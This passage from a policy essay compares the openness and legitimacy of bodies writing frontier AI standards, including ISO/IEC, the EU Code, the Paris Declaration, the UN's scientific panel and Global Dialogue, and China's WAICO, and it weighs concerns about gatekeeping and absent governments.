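The ISO/IEC committee does best on openness because any country's standards body can join and each has one vote. Its impartiality is only medium because many of the experts work for large companies, and a country with a vote but no experts has little influence on the text. The committee's main AI standard so far, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organization should manage its AI systems but includes no tests for frontier models.

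The EU Code is nearly the opposite. The drafters published their drafts, received more than 1,100 submissions and produced the most detailed text of the five. But the independent experts decided without a vote which objections to accept, and governments outside the EU had no formal say. The process also became less transparent at the end, when companies reportedly saw the full final draft before members of the European Parliament did.

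INCITS rates low on openness because other countries' standards bodies have no vote in an American committee. This is normal for a national body, and those foreign bodies would get a vote if ANSI submitted the finished framework to ISO and IEC.

The Paris Declaration does worst. Macron invited about 50 people, the public saw only the finished text, and the signers set no procedure for settling disagreements. Other governments can endorse the Declaration, but they had no part in drafting it. A standard written this way would probably not count as international under the reasoning in the tuna case. The comparison is a little harsh, since the Declaration is only a promise to write standards, and the signers could still choose an open process to write them.

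### Consent and expertise in the Paris group

Defenders of a small coalition can argue that it needs no wider mandate because each member joined freely and governments that stayed out have no new duties. The members also include some of the few governments with relevant expertise. In its first report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. Adding a hundred more governments to the drafting might add very little knowledge about how to test these models.

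The argument from expertise is strong for test methods but much weaker for thresholds. Specialists should decide how many attempts an evaluator allows a model, for example, and few people would feel wronged at being left out of that decision. Experts can also estimate how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, but they have no special authority to decide how much help is acceptable, and a pandemic would spread beyond the countries that had agreed to the risk. The nine governments on the Dutch list of signatories represent about 340 million people, roughly 4 percent of the world's population.

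### The UN's claim to include everyone

In September 2024, the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries were party to all of them, and 118, mostly in the global South, were party to none. Nobody appears to have repeated the count, but the number party to none has almost certainly fallen, because 86 countries signed the New Delhi statement in February 2026. If that statement counted as an eighth initiative, at most 107 of the UN's 193 members would be party to none, though signing a finished statement is a weak form of participation.

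In August 2025, the UN General Assembly responded to this gap by creating the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with all 193 member states invited alongside companies, academics and civil society. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a discussion later that month saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that.

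The United States was the only country to push back when the UN launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. CSIS judged that this made the Dialogue much less relevant in the near term, because global governance is difficult without the country that leads in AI. The founding resolution was also a compromise that left out military uses of AI.

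The scientific panel has 40 members from all five UN regions, who serve in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa chair it. In the July report, the panel warned that by the time the evidence about a risk is clear, it may be too late for officials to act. It called the institutions that could assess models independently "embryonic". It estimated that the United States has 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, which leaves 10 percent for all other countries.

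The panel gives no policy advice. Bengio said that giving it would politicize the panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). The panel therefore cannot write a standard, but governments could use its evidence to set one.

Their trust in that evidence will depend on the independence of the UN Scientific Panel on AI. The main criticism comes from Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry) but did not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions. It published no declarations of its members' interests. It also warned that developers assess their own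 models, yet relied heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues say none of this is evidence of capture, and they want the panel to publish its methods, disagreements and members' interests.

Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel also had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive the panel of expertise, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or taken its money. Declaring the ties would take little effort, and other scientific bodies already require it. The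 European Medicines Agency, for example, publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

Governments also disagree about what independence means. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article and had negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have a link to the panel's administration and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The developing countries relied on input legitimacy, since they wanted governments to represent their people, while the richer countries cared more about throughput legitimacy and feared that governments would interfere with the science. Both concerns were reasonable. The resolution they adopted left most of the panel's rules undecided.

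### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China offers a third route. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, and China became the first to approve the agreement at home, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

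WAICO has two advantages over the Paris group. Just seven of its members (China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia, Viet Nam and Iran) have about 2.5 billion people, or 30 percent of the world's population. China is also home to several leading developers and could order them to follow a WAICO standard, whereas the US government does not back the text that American developers signed in Paris.

Several of these governments do not hold free elections, so their signatures are weak evidence of what their people want. China also proposed the organization, hosts it and approved it first, as critics of an American-led body would expect the United States to do. The table lists WAICO's impartiality as unclear because the organization has not yet shown how it would settle a disagreement between China and a smaller member.

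WAICO could compete with existing standards bodies. Its main functions include harmonizing technical standards, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. ISO and IEC already do this, and China votes in both. But WAICO may become mainly a channel for technology and training. China says WAICO will focus on practical partnerships and help for countries in the global South, which is what many of its members want most.

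Countries have been able to join more than one camp. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and it joined the American-led Pax Silica in June.

### Safety rules as gatekeeping

Many governments outside the leading AI powers worry more about losing access to the technology than about who hosts the meetings. At the Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar concerns from other countries. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every state should have had a chance to shape the rules. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in writing them. Nigeria's government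 was more hostile and refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia".

Safety rules could keep newcomers out in several ways. A licensing system might freeze the number of companies allowed to train the most capable models. OpenAI could afford expensive tests more easily than a start-up in Lagos could. Limits on open-weight models would take away models that poorer countries can run on their own computers and adapt to their own languages.

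The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the precedent many diplomats remember. It let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them and barred the other members from acquiring any. India called this discriminatory and never joined. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own AI models at the UN in September 2026.

Supporters of frontier standards can reply that a high threshold exempts nearly every developer outside the United States and China. This is true today, but developers in any country that caught up would lose the exemption, which is when Pakistan's concern would apply.

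Published rules can also reduce gatekeeping. When the US government restricted two Anthropic models in June, it did so by nationality, so a Kenyan hospital with excellent security lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else. If a standard had listed the safeguards users needed, the hospital could at least have applied for access. The Paris signers have not promised such a standard, though the leaders did say in the Call that countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. South Africa and Kenya were among the first to sign it, which shows that a country can want both safety rules and a share in writing them.

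These governments hold different positions. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye asked for a UN convention on AI, while President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate in advance. Inviting more of them would bring a coalition more signatures but also harder disagreements.

### What American absence changes

Americans have a particular claim to be heard on frontier AI standards. They work for the developers, pay the taxes that would fund a rescue after a disaster, and live under the only government that can fully bind those companies. If Canada, Japan and seven others agreed on a limit that OpenAI then followed everywhere, American voters would live with a rule that none of their national representatives had approved. Kratsios' objection to foreign control therefore has some merit, even for people who disagree with him about the risks.

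But the US government had a chance to take part. Bessent joined the discussion in Paris, and the text remains open for signature. A country that declines to take part has less reason to complain than one that was never invited. Some Americans also take part in other ways, though none of them can speak for the country. Stanford researchers helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, and elected legislators in California require large developers to explain how they use international standards.

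American absence might help, since no single state would dominate the drafting, though the gain is likely to be small. Other governments could be more willing to trust a test that Washington had not shaped, as some were more willing to trust ICANN after 2016. But at the UN in 2025, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, warned against AI governance becoming a game for a "club of wealthy nations", and of the nine governments on the Dutch list, all but Sierra Leone's represent high-income countries. American companies may also have more influence over the text if the US government is absent.

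On balance, US absence makes a shared threshold less legitimate but makes little difference to a shared test method. The absence of nearly all poorer countries is a bigger problem for the Paris group, and the signers could fix much of it without US help.

### Whether companies can sign for a country

CSIS sees American companies' involvement in the UN's Dialogue as "an alternative layer of legitimacy and influence". Microsoft and Meta spoke at its launch in 2025, but the US government stayed away. The Paris text went further, since both companies and governments signed it.

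Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI would have to do most of the work that the Paris Declaration describes, so their consent carries some weight, and their signatures suggest that they think the work is feasible. But the American public may want stricter standards, and the companies have no authority to speak for it. Their executives answer to boards and investors, who did not choose them to represent the public.

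Company signatures can help get a standard used, but they cannot replace a government's consent. ICH's rule that only regulators may adopt a guideline would suit the Paris signers for the same reason.

The Paris group has the standing to write test methods and report formats, and its governments can set conditions for their own markets, but the group does not have the standing to decide for everyone how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable. It could gain more standing by publishing its drafts, answering comments from countries that did not sign, and submitting its finished test methods to ISO and IEC, where China, India and Brazil would have a vote. It could also pay for evaluators from poorer countries to join the drafting. Kenya would be an easy first choice, since it signed the Call and already belongs to the evaluation network.
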